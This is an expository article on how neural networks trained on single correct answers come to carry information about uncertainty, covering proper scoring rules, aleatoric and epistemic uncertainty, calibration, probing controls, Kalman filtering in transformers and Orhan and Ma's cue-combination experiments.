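# How neural networks trained on single correct answers come to represent uncertainty

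## Point targets, uncertainty and what counts as a representation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. In most training sets, each example pairs an input with one correct answer, such as a photograph with the label "dog", a medical record with a blood pressure, or a passage of text with the next word. Such an answer is called a *point target* because it gives a single number, label or token (a word or a piece of a word) and no measure of its uncertainty. A photograph may be labelled "dog" even if it is so blurry that half of all viewers would call the animal a wolf.

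Networks trained on point targets often still hold information about uncertainty. Some language models give probabilities that closely match how often they are right, and researchers have recovered confidence estimates from the internal activity of others. Such information is a *by-product* when the training loss, the formula that scores outputs against targets, does not directly reward it.

A network trained on point targets can still output a probability distribution. An image classifier with a thousand categories, for example, learns from one label per picture but outputs a thousand probabilities. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) distinguishes these distribution outputs from point-wise outputs, which are bare predictions. How much a distribution output reveals about uncertainty depends largely on the loss.

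### Two losses and the outputs that minimise them

For numerical targets the usual loss is squared error, (a − y)², where a is the output and y the target. Suppose the same input occurs many times with varying targets. The average loss then splits into two parts:

average of (a − y)² = (a − mean of y)² + variance of y

The output affects only the first part, so the best output is the mean of the targets for that input, the *conditional mean*. If one input has targets of 9 and 11 equally often, and another has targets of 0 and 20 equally often, the best output is 10 for both. The remaining loss is 1 for the first input and 100 for the second. No choice of output can lower it, and a single number can't also express it. When the output is 10, each training example still pushes it up or down, ten times harder for the second input than for the first, but the pushes cancel on average.

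Other losses for single numbers lead to other summaries, such as the median for absolute error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a loss leads to the mean exactly when it is a Bregman function, a family that includes squared error. Whichever summary the loss selects, the output does not include the spread around it.

Classifiers and language models mostly train on cross-entropy. The network gives a probability to every possible label, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Consider a bent coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If the network gives heads a probability q, its expected loss is

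−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, this comes to 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.76 at q = 0.9, with a minimum of 0.61 at q = 0.7. The best output is therefore 0.7, even though every label in the training data is either "heads" or "tails".

A loss with this property is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. It is strictly proper if no other prediction does equally well, as is the case for cross-entropy. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, liken the role of strictly proper rules in estimating conditional distributions to that of squared error in estimating the conditional mean. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted to score weather forecasters in a way that gave them no reason to state anything but their best estimate. His rule for a yes-or-no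 event was (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier's rule is squared error, which is minimized in expectation by predicting the mean. If a variable takes only the values 0 and 1, its mean is the probability of a 1, so the mean determines the whole distribution. Mean blood pressure doesn't determine how blood pressure is distributed. Whether an output conveys uncertainty therefore depends on both the loss and what the output can express.

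These results describe the best possible output, given unlimited data and a network flexible enough to produce it. Real training sets are finite, and if every input occurs only once, a large enough network can drive its training cross-entropy towards zero by giving each observed label a probability near 1 instead of outputting the 0.7. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a trained network comes close to the ideal.

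It follows that the question "is uncertainty a by-product?" depends on the loss. For a network that outputs one number under squared error, any trace of spread would count. Even here there are tasks in which the best single number depends on how noisy each piece of evidence is, as when an observer combines two cues or a Kalman filter tracks a moving object, and accuracy alone then favours a network that takes the noise into account. Under cross-entropy the loss directly rewards correct probabilities for the immediate output, so the interesting information lies further away. A language model earns credit for the probability of each next token and none for estimating whether its whole answer will be true. Given a question about the capital of Australia, it may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", with low confidence in either wording and none of that doubt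 about the city. (Researchers get around this with *semantic confidence*, the share of sampled answers that fall in the most common meaning.)

### Chance and ignorance

A probability of 50% can come from very different situations. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might say 50% to both. The uncertainty about the coin is *aleatoric*: it is due to noise in the outcome, and remains even if the process that generates the data is fully known. The uncertainty about the word is *epistemic*, due to the learner's ignorance of that process, and a dictionary removes it. (The word means "head".)

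A standard way to measure the two starts from a collection of candidate models, all of them plausible given the data. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, set out the usual decomposition, which uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + mutual information between outcome and model

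The average entropy is the aleatoric part. The mutual information, which measures how much knowing which model is right would reduce the uncertainty, is the epistemic part. Suppose two candidate models of a coin both predict heads with 50% probability. Their average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of one bit, all of it aleatoric. If instead one model is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails, the average and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is epistemic.

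Nobody who sees only the averaged 50% can tell these cases apart. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, conclude that a classifier's single list of probabilities captures only aleatoric uncertainty, and that epistemic uncertainty generally requires a "second-order" representation, which expresses uncertainty about the probabilities. Their conclusion concerns what that single output can express, and the network's internal activity might still distinguish a coin from an unknown word.

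The terms are less settled than the textbook examples suggest. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment* (2025) discusses a case much like the two contradictory models above. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum there if it means disagreement among models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible, because only two are left.

Many authors also define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the mutual-information measure. Young's counterexample has two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data come from input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at input 1 equals a hidden bit that has no effect at input 0. A learner would therefore learn nothing about input 1 from more examples at input 0, but could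 learn the hidden bit from one example at input 1. The mutual-information measure classes all of the uncertainty about the label at input 1 as epistemic, while the "more data" definition classes none of it that way. Defining epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the data-generating process avoids the conflict, because this definition doesn't require that more of the same data would help.

### Calibration and discrimination

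A confidence score can be good in two ways. It has good *calibration* if stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It has good *discrimination* if it ranks right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is how often the bet wins, so chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. To measure calibration, they group answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

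Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Two possible confidence scores might look like this:

| | Confidence in the six right answers | Confidence in the four wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score B | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.0 |

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) use score A in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* to show that a perfectly calibrated score can fail to discriminate at all between correct and incorrect answers. Score B is badly overconfident about its errors but separates them perfectly from the correct answers. Score A's defect is more serious, because it gives every answer the same number and no rescaling can separate them. Someone with a few checked answers could fix score B by mapping 0.85 to 0 and 0.99 to 1. This would make it perfectly calibrated and leave the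 AUROC unchanged, since the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Weak discrimination makes a model less useful even when its calibration is good. Yona and her co-authors simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. If the model withheld doubtful answers to bring its error rate down to 5%, it would also withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, it would still withhold about 28% of them.

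### Visible, decodable, used

Evidence that a network "represents" uncertainty comes in three grades. The uncertainty may be *visible in the output*, as when a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. It may be *decodable* from the network's *hidden states*, the vectors of activations at each layer and position between input and output. To test this, researchers freeze the network and train a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that predicts the quantity of interest from the hidden states. Finally, the network may have *used* the information, which means that changing it inside the network changes the output as predicted.

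Neuroscientists face the same problem with brains. In *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) point out that uncertainty is a property of an observer's beliefs but is easy to confuse with a property of the world. A low-contrast image of a tilted grating leaves a viewer unsure of the angle, so neurons that respond to contrast will correlate with uncertainty even if they have nothing else to do with it. Walker and colleagues argue that, to count as a representation of uncertainty, neural activity should follow uncertainty when contrast stays fixed, and ideally it should also affect behaviour. Similarly, a probe that predicts a language model's mistakes may only have detected that the question mentions an obscure person.

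Decodability is weak evidence on its own, because a network that has learned nothing still passes on information about its input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon's brain that "responded" to photographs of people in emotional scenes. The paper compares BERT, an early language model, with 100 copies that have random weights, using probes trained on each layer to tell positive from negative film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than those on the random copies.

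A second test in the same work was more encouraging. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The word vectors at the model's input already explained about 45% of the variation in location. When the experimenters kept those vectors but randomised every later layer, the last layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers clearly exceeded this baseline, so training had added something, but much less than if the baseline had been guessing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) offers one reason for such high baselines: random networks largely preserve the structure of their inputs, and may even amplify it.

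The probe can also learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by giving each word a random label and training the same probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. Its *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews these controls and notes that linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than more complex ones. For uncertainty, sensible baselines would include an untrained network, the input alone and the network's own output probabilities. A probe that beats all of them has found something that the network learned in training and that its output does not already show.

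Even then, the network may not use it. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers deleted a decodable property, such as part of speech, from a language model's hidden states and measured the damage to its predictions. Deleting a property that probes decoded accurately did not always reduce performance much. However, a lack of damage does not prove that the network ignored the property. If two pathways can each produce an output on their own, removing one changes nothing, although the network was using both.

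The grade of evidence needed depends on the question. The first question is when training on point targets produces information about uncertainty at all, and a convincing answer would show that networks use this information. The second is whether the information remains after fine-tuning, the later training on instructions, preferences or rewards that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning may change the output and the hidden states by different amounts. The third is whether the information is reliable enough for a *monitor*, a separate check that reads a model's outputs or hidden states and flags cases for review or refusal. A monitor could use information that the model itself never uses, provided that the information separates right answers from wrong ones, including on inputs unlike those used to build the monitor.

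## Theory: when a point prediction requires uncertainty

A network may need information about the reliability of its evidence to compute the conditional mean, even though the mean does not describe the spread. Whether the network needs this information depends on the task and the loss.

### Combining two readings

Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature and give readings y₁ and y₂. Their errors are independent and average zero, with variances v₁ and v₂, and there is no other information about the temperature. A weighted average w·y₁ + (1 − w)·y₂ then has an expected squared error of w²v₁ + (1 − w)²v₂. This is smallest at w = v₂/(v₁ + v₂), which gives

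best estimate = (y₁/v₁ + y₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

The weight of each reading is proportional to its *precision*, which is one over its variance. Precisions add, so the combined estimate has a variance of 1/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂), which is smaller than that of either reading. If the errors are normally distributed, this estimate is also the conditional mean, and no other function of the readings has a lower expected squared error.

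Suppose one thermometer reads 10 with variance 1 and another reads 14 with variance 4. The best estimate of the temperature is (10 + 3.5)/1.25 = 10.8. If the variances are swapped, it is (2.5 + 14)/1.25 = 13.2. The readings are the same in both cases, so no function of the readings alone can give both answers. A network with no information about which thermometer was more accurate could do no better than the plain average of 12. Its expected squared error would be 1.25 instead of 0.8, an increase of 56%.

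### Tracking a quantity over time

The Kalman filter applies the same weighting repeatedly, combining each new reading with an estimate based on all the earlier ones. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, it is the optimal recursive estimator in mean squared error when the system is linear and both the noise and the initial belief are normal. The simplest version tracks a single number that drifts between readings by a random step of variance q. Each reading y has an error variance of r. If m is the current estimate and P its variance, the filter processes a new reading in four steps:

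P⁻ = P + q  
K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + r)  
new m = m + K(y − m)  
new P = (1 − K)P⁻

The first step adds the uncertainty due to drift. The *gain* K is the weight on the new reading, given by the thermometer formula with variances P⁻ and r. The estimate then moves a fraction K of the way towards the reading, and its variance shrinks.

The reading y appears only in the step for m. The variance and the gain depend on the noise levels and the starting variance, not on the readings. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026), which applies the filter to language modelling, gives an update for the precision that contains noise terms but no observed values.

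If the noise levels are constant and known, the variance follows a fixed schedule. With q = 1, r = 2 and a starting variance of 4, the gains are 0.71, 0.55 and 0.51, and they settle at 0.5. From then on, the filter averages the old estimate and the new reading. A network with that 0.5 built into its weights could match the filter without representing the uncertainty of any particular case. To match the first few steps as well, it would only need to track its position in the sequence.

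This shortcut fails when reliability varies between cases. Suppose the filter has settled, so that P⁻ = 2, and the next reading may be good (r = 2) or poor (r = 18). The good reading gets a gain of 0.5 and the poor one 0.1. The estimate's variance is then 1 after the good reading and 1.8 after the poor one, which changes the gain for the following reading. If the estimate is 10 in both cases and the following reading is 14 with r = 2, the best new estimate is 12.0 after the good reading and 12.3 after the poor one. To get both right, a network needs to keep information about the reliability of past readings in addition to the estimate.

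### When the loss or the target brings in the spread

A loss can also make the best output depend on uncertainty if it penalises errors more in one direction than the other. A baker who loses more money by running out of bread than by having loaves left over should bake more than the expected demand, and the safety margin should grow with the uncertainty. The 0.9 quantile loss is 0.9 per unit of error when the output is too low and 0.1 per unit when it is too high. The expected loss is lowest when the target has a 90% chance of falling below the output. For a normal distribution, this point is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 10, the best output is about 11.3 if the standard deviation is 1 and 12.6 if it is 2.

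Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, show that for normal distributions and any loss that depends only on the forecast error, the best forecast is the conditional mean plus an adjustment that depends on the loss and the conditional variance. A network can learn this adjustment as a single number if the variance is constant, but a constant adjustment is suboptimal if the variance changes. For one loss, which rises roughly exponentially on one side and linearly on the other, they find that an adjustment suited to the average variance does worse than no adjustment when the variance is very low.

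Even under squared error, the best prediction can depend on the spread of an uncertain quantity if the target is a curved function of that quantity. Suppose the side of a square has a mean of 10. The mean of its area is 100 plus the variance of the side, so the best prediction of the area is 101 if the variance is 1 and 104 if it is 4. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* gives a more extreme example, a simulated asset whose value is the square of a random number with mean zero and a variance that changes daily. The best forecast under squared error is that day's variance.

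In the opposite case, the target is f(x) plus noise that averages zero but varies in size with the input x. The squared-error optimum is then f(x) everywhere, and computing it doesn't require the noise level. A network might still learn the noise level, for example because the same input features help to predict f(x), but the loss gives no reason to expect this. When data are limited, noisier examples give a poorer estimate of f(x), so a statistician would give them less weight. But that weighting is part of the training procedure, and the trained function need not contain the noise level.

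### A general criterion

These cases suggest the general criterion that a network must keep information about uncertainty when two situations have the same current estimate but require different later outputs. If its internal state were the same in both, the same later input would produce the same output in both, and at least one of those outputs would be suboptimal. "Later" can mean a later time step or a later layer that makes further use of the estimate.

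In the thermometer example, the variances affect the combined estimate only through their ratio, so readings of 10 and 14 give 10.8 whether the variances are 1 and 4 or 4 and 16. A network that outputs only this estimate can discard the difference between the two cases. But the estimate's own variance is 0.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. If a third thermometer, with variance 4, then reads 20, the best estimates become 12.3 and 14.9. A network that may receive a third reading must therefore retain the difference. For this reason, Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, used a third cue to test what small trained networks had retained.

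In the Kalman filter's setting, the estimate and its variance determine the best response to any later reading, so nothing else about the past needs to be kept. Other processes require more than an estimate and a variance. For a process with a hidden condition, the full summary of the past is the *belief state*, the probability distribution over that condition given the observations so far. Researchers have looked for belief states inside trained sequence models.

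Under this criterion, a network could hold the information as a variance, a precision, a gain or the raw signs of reliability in its input. But it does not always need to store the information. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can access earlier positions in its input at every step, so it could recompute the reliability of old readings when a new one arrives.

The criterion also describes the best possible network, and a network that falls short of it may have only slightly higher error. In the filtering example, using a gain of 0.5 after the poor reading instead of the correct 0.58 would raise the expected squared error at that step by only about 3%. With the two thermometers, ignoring reliability raises it by 56%. Training is more likely to produce a representation of uncertainty when the error would be much higher without one.

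### What a transformer can represent and what it learns

Two constructions show that a transformer can carry out Kalman filtering, but only one of them involves a variance. Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, build a one-layer transformer that receives its own recent estimates along with the readings. From each pair of estimate and reading, it computes the estimate that one filter step would produce. Attention, which combines information from different positions, then averages these results, giving more weight to those closest to the newest one. If the attention weights fall off steeply enough, the average is almost equal to the newest result. Because the filter's dynamics shrink old errors, the gap to the true Kalman estimate can be kept below any chosen bound at all times. This construction covers the constant-noise case, where the gain is a fixed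 matrix in the transformer's parameters and no variance has to be computed.

Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, construct the filter's full recursion, including the covariance matrix, which extends the variance to several hidden quantities. They break the filter into matrix multiplication, division by a number, weighted addition and transposition, all of which attention heads can approximate. Blank entries in the input serve as working memory for the estimate and the covariance. They present the construction as a proof of what transformers can represent, with no guarantee that training will find it.

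They also trained standard transformers on simulated sequences, using squared error on the readings as the loss. Each sequence came from a new randomly chosen system with eight hidden variables. As the model received more readings, its predictions approached those of the Kalman filter. With smaller models or shorter sequences, the predictions were closer to those of simple regression methods, which ignore how the system changes over time. When they also withheld the rules of the system, the large model failed on the eight-variable task, and its predictions resembled those of a crude regression method. With two hidden variables, the same model's predictions came close to those of a Kalman filter that had all the missing information.

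The match with the filter is informative because each reading measured a different random mixture of the hidden variables, so the covariance followed no fixed schedule that the weights could have stored. Good predictions therefore had to reflect the uncertainty of the individual case in some form. The model need not have contained a covariance matrix, though, because one large weighted regression over all the readings can give the same estimates. Withholding the noise levels hardly affected accuracy. Akram and Vikalo take this as a sign that the model may infer them, but a filter tuned to typical noise levels might have been nearly as accurate.

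### Uncertainty about one's own probabilities

A network can be uncertain about its own probabilities as well as about the quantity it predicts. A sensible estimate of a coin's chance of heads is about 70% after either seven heads in ten tosses or 7,000 in 10,000, but the second estimate is far more reliable. Several methods try to represent this difference by training a network to output a distribution Q over possible probabilities. Ideally, Q would be wide after ten tosses and narrow after 10,000.

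Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that the usual losses for this purpose do not reward a faithful Q. One common loss averages an ordinary loss, such as cross-entropy, over the probabilities in Q. Suppose 70% of the tosses are heads. If Q puts all its weight on 0.7, the average cross-entropy is 0.61. If Q is split evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, which also average 0.7, the loss is 0.73. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the probability, so spreading Q out around the same mean can never lower the loss. The best Q is therefore a single point, which indicates complete certainty, whether there have been ten tosses or 10,000.

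A common remedy is to penalize Q, with strength λ, for departing from uniform. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin, using the Brier score as the ordinary loss, and measured the entropy of the best Q. An entropy of zero means that all the weight is on one probability, and 9.97 means that Q is uniform.

| Penalty strength λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
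| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

With the two larger penalties, Q narrows as tosses accumulate. But after the same ten tosses, Q ranges from a single point to almost uniform, depending on λ, which the experimenter chose. A coin that landed heads only 5% of the time gave similar results. The theorems show that Q stays at a single point if λ is too small and doesn't settle on the true probability if λ is too large. They don't rule out a range in between that avoids both problems.

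A different loss would not solve the problem. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the optimal prediction under an uncertain belief depends only on the belief's mean. If one person thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, and another is sure it is 0.7, both give heads a probability of 0.7 on the next toss. Both therefore expect the same loss from any given Q, so no loss on that toss can make a wide Q uniquely best for the first person and a narrow Q uniquely best for the second. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extend the analysis to regression and to broad classes of losses. They conclude that there seems to be no strictly proper scoring rule for second-order predictions, and that learning at this level needs a prior, which is an assumption, made before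 seeing any data, about which probabilities are plausible.

This rules out one way of obtaining epistemic uncertainty, which is to have a model output it and score that output against single outcomes. It doesn't affect ordinary probabilities, so the link between low loss and good calibration still holds. Ignorance can also widen an ordinary prediction. *CLEAR* (2025) gives the example of a quantity with a noise standard deviation of 1 around a mean that is itself uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10. The correct predictive distribution has a standard deviation of about 10.05, and the quantile loss rewards intervals of that width. The loss does not reward a model for stating how much of the width is due to ignorance.

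The obstacle also weakens if the training data contain more than one outcome for the same situation. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) considers a model that gives a 50% chance that a bone in an X-ray needs a cast. Either the scans that get this prediction are ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not, and the model cannot tell them apart. One label per scan cannot distinguish these cases, because the labels split evenly in both. But if two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on about half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

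Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method that uses ordinary cross-entropy. The network predicts two independent answers to the same question and sees the first before it predicts the second. A network that already knows the true probabilities gains nothing from the first answer. For a perfectly calibrated network, the variance of the true probability of an answer, among inputs that the network does not distinguish, is

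p(answer) × [p(same answer again, having seen it once) − p(answer)]

For a coin that the network knows to be fair, this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For a coin that has either two heads or two tails, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The method needs repeated answers, which are not always available. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome occurs only once.

Sequences can supply repetition without special labelling. If every training sequence consists of tosses of a new coin, with all biases equally common, the best prediction is 50% heads both before the first toss and after 100 heads and 100 tails. One more head should raise the prediction to 67% for the new coin, but only to 50.2% for the coin already tossed 200 times. By the general criterion, a network that predicts each toss well must therefore distinguish an unfamiliar coin from one it has good evidence is fair, even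 though every target is a single toss. The same reasoning applies to text in which one unknown fact affects many later words. It does not extend to inputs unlike the training data, because the training loss does not include predictions on them.

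## Small networks trained to combine noisy cues

Under the general criterion, a network must keep information about reliability only if a later output depends on it. Orhan and Ma trained small networks on several tasks in which the best answer depends on reliability and on one in which it does not. The feedback was always only a value or label. They found information about reliability in the hidden layers even of networks trained on the task that does not require it.

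### Inputs, tasks and feedback

Each quantity reached the network through a population of simulated neurons, usually 50. Every neuron had a preferred value and fired most, on average, when the true value was close to it. The actual number of spikes was random and followed a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A neuron that averages 4 spikes has a standard deviation of 2, half its mean. One that averages 100 has a standard deviation of 10, a tenth of its mean. Orhan and Ma controlled reliability by multiplying a population's average responses by a *gain* that changed from trial to trial. A higher gain meant more spikes and a more reliable signal. (This gain has nothing to do with the gain K of the Kalman filter.)

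With such inputs, the best estimate from two cues is approximately the average preferred value across all their spikes. Suppose one population produces 40 spikes, from neurons whose preferred values average 10, and another produces 10 spikes, from neurons whose preferred values average 14. The average across all 50 spikes is (400 + 140)/50 = 10.8, the same result the inverse-variance formula gave for two thermometers with variances of 1 and 4. The more reliable population gets four times the weight because it produces four times as many spikes. This approximation is less accurate when spikes are scarce, as in most of the experiments, so Orhan and Ma computed the optimal estimates numerically.

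The networks had no parts designed for handling uncertainty. Each of 200 hidden units took a weighted sum of the spike counts, added a constant called a bias, and replaced any negative result with zero. Units of this type are called ReLUs. The output was a weighted sum of the hidden activity, squeezed to between 0 and 1 in tasks with labels. For the filtering task, which needs memory, the hidden units also fed back into one another. The seven main tasks came from research on perception:

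| Task | What the network had to estimate | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cue combination | One quantity, from two populations | True value |
| Coordinate transformation | An object's position relative to the head, from its position relative to the eye and the direction of the eye | True value |
| Kalman filtering | The current value of a drifting signal | True value |
| Binary categorization | Which of two categories an orientation came from, when both have the same mean but different spreads | Correct label |
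| Causal inference | Whether two signals had the same source | Correct label |
| Stimulus demixing | Which of four odours were present in a mixture | Correct labels |
| Visual search | Whether a target was among four items | Correct label |

Training minimised squared error for values and cross-entropy for labels. No target contained a gain, a variance or a probability.

### Performance against the optimum

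For tasks with numerical answers, Orhan and Ma compared the network's root-mean-square error (RMSE) with that of the optimal estimate:

fractional RMSE = 100 × (network RMSE − optimal RMSE) / optimal RMSE

In the thermometer example, ignoring reliability raised the RMSE from 0.89 to 1.12, a fractional RMSE of 25%. Tasks with labels used a similar scale for the output probabilities, where 0% means the probabilities are exactly right and 100% means they are no better than the base rates of the labels.

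A low score would be little evidence that a network used reliability if a method that ignored reliability could match it. Orhan and Ma therefore built reference models that made the best possible estimate from each cue but then weighted all cues equally. For tasks with labels, the reference models assumed a single reliability for all inputs, set to whichever value worked best. The trained networks came close to the optimum, and the reference models did much worse.

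In Nature Communications' *Peer Review File*, one reviewer called the theoretical contribution "relatively incremental" and expected few neural network researchers to be surprised by the result. Orhan and Ma accept that a network with enough units and data can approximate the conditional mean, but reply that this doesn't explain why small networks and modest training sets were enough. In every task, the number of hidden units needed to get close to the optimum grew more slowly than the number of inputs. At the steepest rate they measured, ten times as many inputs would require about 3.6 times as many hidden units.

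They also tested networks on combinations of reliability that were missing from training. One cue-combination network learned from only 50 examples, in which both populations had a gain of 5 or both had a gain of 25. They tested it on all 25 pairs of gains from 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and its fractional RMSE was 10.9%. That figure alone does not show that the network weighted the cues by reliability, because a plain average of two ideal estimates would have a fractional RMSE of about 9% on the same pairs if errors are normally distributed. The plain average does this well because the gains in most pairs are not very different.

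Better evidence comes from trials in which the two populations signalled different values, so the output showed the weight on each cue. The weights followed the optimal rule as the gain ratio varied from 1:5 to 5:1. Training had included no conflicts and no unequal gains, so a plain average would have fitted the training examples almost as well. Orhan and Ma attribute the result partly to the networks' inductive biases, meaning how they tend to behave outside the training range. The input format probably helped too, since a network that treats all spikes alike automatically gives more weight to the population that produces more of them.

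### The frozen-layer test

Orhan and Ma tested whether the hidden layer also contains information about the estimate's uncertainty, which an accurate estimate alone does not show. They trained a network on two cues, froze its hidden layer and built that layer into a larger network with a third input population. They then trained the rest of the larger network to combine all three cues. Information about the first two could reach the output only through the frozen layer.

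As with the three thermometers, a frozen layer that passed on only the combined estimate of the first two cues would not be enough to reach the optimum. The larger networks came close to it, so the layer must have kept most of the information about how reliable those cues were. Networks first trained on absolute error instead of squared error also passed the test.

Coordinate transformation gave a more informative result. If an object is 10 degrees right of where the eye is pointing, and the eye is pointing 5 degrees right, the object is 15 degrees right of the head. When both numbers are uncertain, the best estimate of the sum is the sum of the best estimates, regardless of which is more reliable. (This is exact only if all positions are equally likely beforehand.) A network could therefore do this task well without keeping any information about reliability. Yet when Orhan and Ma froze the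 hidden layer of a network trained on this task and used it in a larger network for three-cue combination, the larger network again came close to the optimum.

One likely reason is that the network had to correct for the gain even though the answer didn't depend on it. Doubling the gain doubles the expected spike counts but should leave the estimate at 15 degrees. The optimal formula does this by dividing by a quantity that grows with the spike counts. A layer of ReLUs cannot divide exactly, so its activity changes with the gain, and the output weights have to cancel those changes. Information about the gain can therefore remain in the layer just before the output.

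Training also put little pressure on the network to remove the information. The hidden layer had 200 units for 100 inputs, and squared error does not penalise hidden activity that the output weights cancel. Orhan and Ma cite mathematical results showing that even a few random weighted sums can preserve most of the information in an input. They expect other networks to retain information about uncertainty for the same reason. If they are right, a wide layer close to the input retains this information by default. A much narrower layer, or one many layers further from the input, might lose more, but they did not run the frozen-layer test on networks with such layers.

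### Sparser activity for more reliable cues

Orhan and Ma also worked out how the hidden layer carried this information. In the coordinate-transformation network, the weights from the input were negative on average and the biases were positive. As the gain rose, the total input to more units fell below zero, and those units stopped responding. But the inputs to different units also spread further apart, so the units that stayed active responded more strongly.

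Their formula for the average response can illustrate this. Suppose that the weighted input across hidden units has a mean of −0.5 times the gain and a standard deviation equal to the gain, while the biases have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Then:

| Gain | Share of units active | Average activity of active units | Average activity of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.23 | 0.92 |
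| 1 | 64% | 1.33 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.78 | 0.89 |

Average hidden activity hardly changes when the gain quadruples, which helps keep the output steady, but the share of silent units varies with the gain. In the trained network, the sparsity of hidden activity had a correlation of 0.81 with average input activity, which rises with the gain. Average hidden activity had a correlation of only 0.09 with average input activity, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

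Other tasks produced a different pattern. In causal inference, the output has to change with the gain, because higher reliability makes a common source more probable when two signals agree closely. In the networks trained on this task, the weights and biases averaged close to zero, the share of active units stayed roughly constant, and average activity rose with the gain. In visual search and stimulus demixing, the gain was also linked to average activity, but only weakly to sparsity.

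The pattern also depended on the readout. When Orhan and Ma divided the output by the total hidden activity, the division cancelled the gain, and networks trained on numerical tasks encoded reliability in the average level of their activity rather than in its sparsity. One reviewer asked whether the sparsity result meant much, since nobody knows which readout the brain uses. Orhan and Ma replied that neuroscientists commonly assume a weighted sum. The objection matters less for an artificial network, whose readout is known, but a search for sparse activity could still miss information that a differently built network encodes in another form.

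Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget (2021) show in *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits* that correlations between uncertainty and average statistics of neural responses can be very misleading. They recommend decoding the whole probability distribution from the activity. The frozen-layer test follows this advice more closely than the sparsity correlation does, because it measures what a later stage can do with the activity.

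### Keeping information and computing it

In the main experiments, the hidden layer's input already contains information about how reliable the evidence is. The precision of a population's signal is proportional to its total spike count, so adding up the inputs is enough to recover it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) states the general principle that a chain of processing steps can preserve or lose information about a feature, but never add to it. Later stages can only make the information easier to use or separate it from other information. The frozen-layer test therefore shows that training largely preserved the information, not that training created it.

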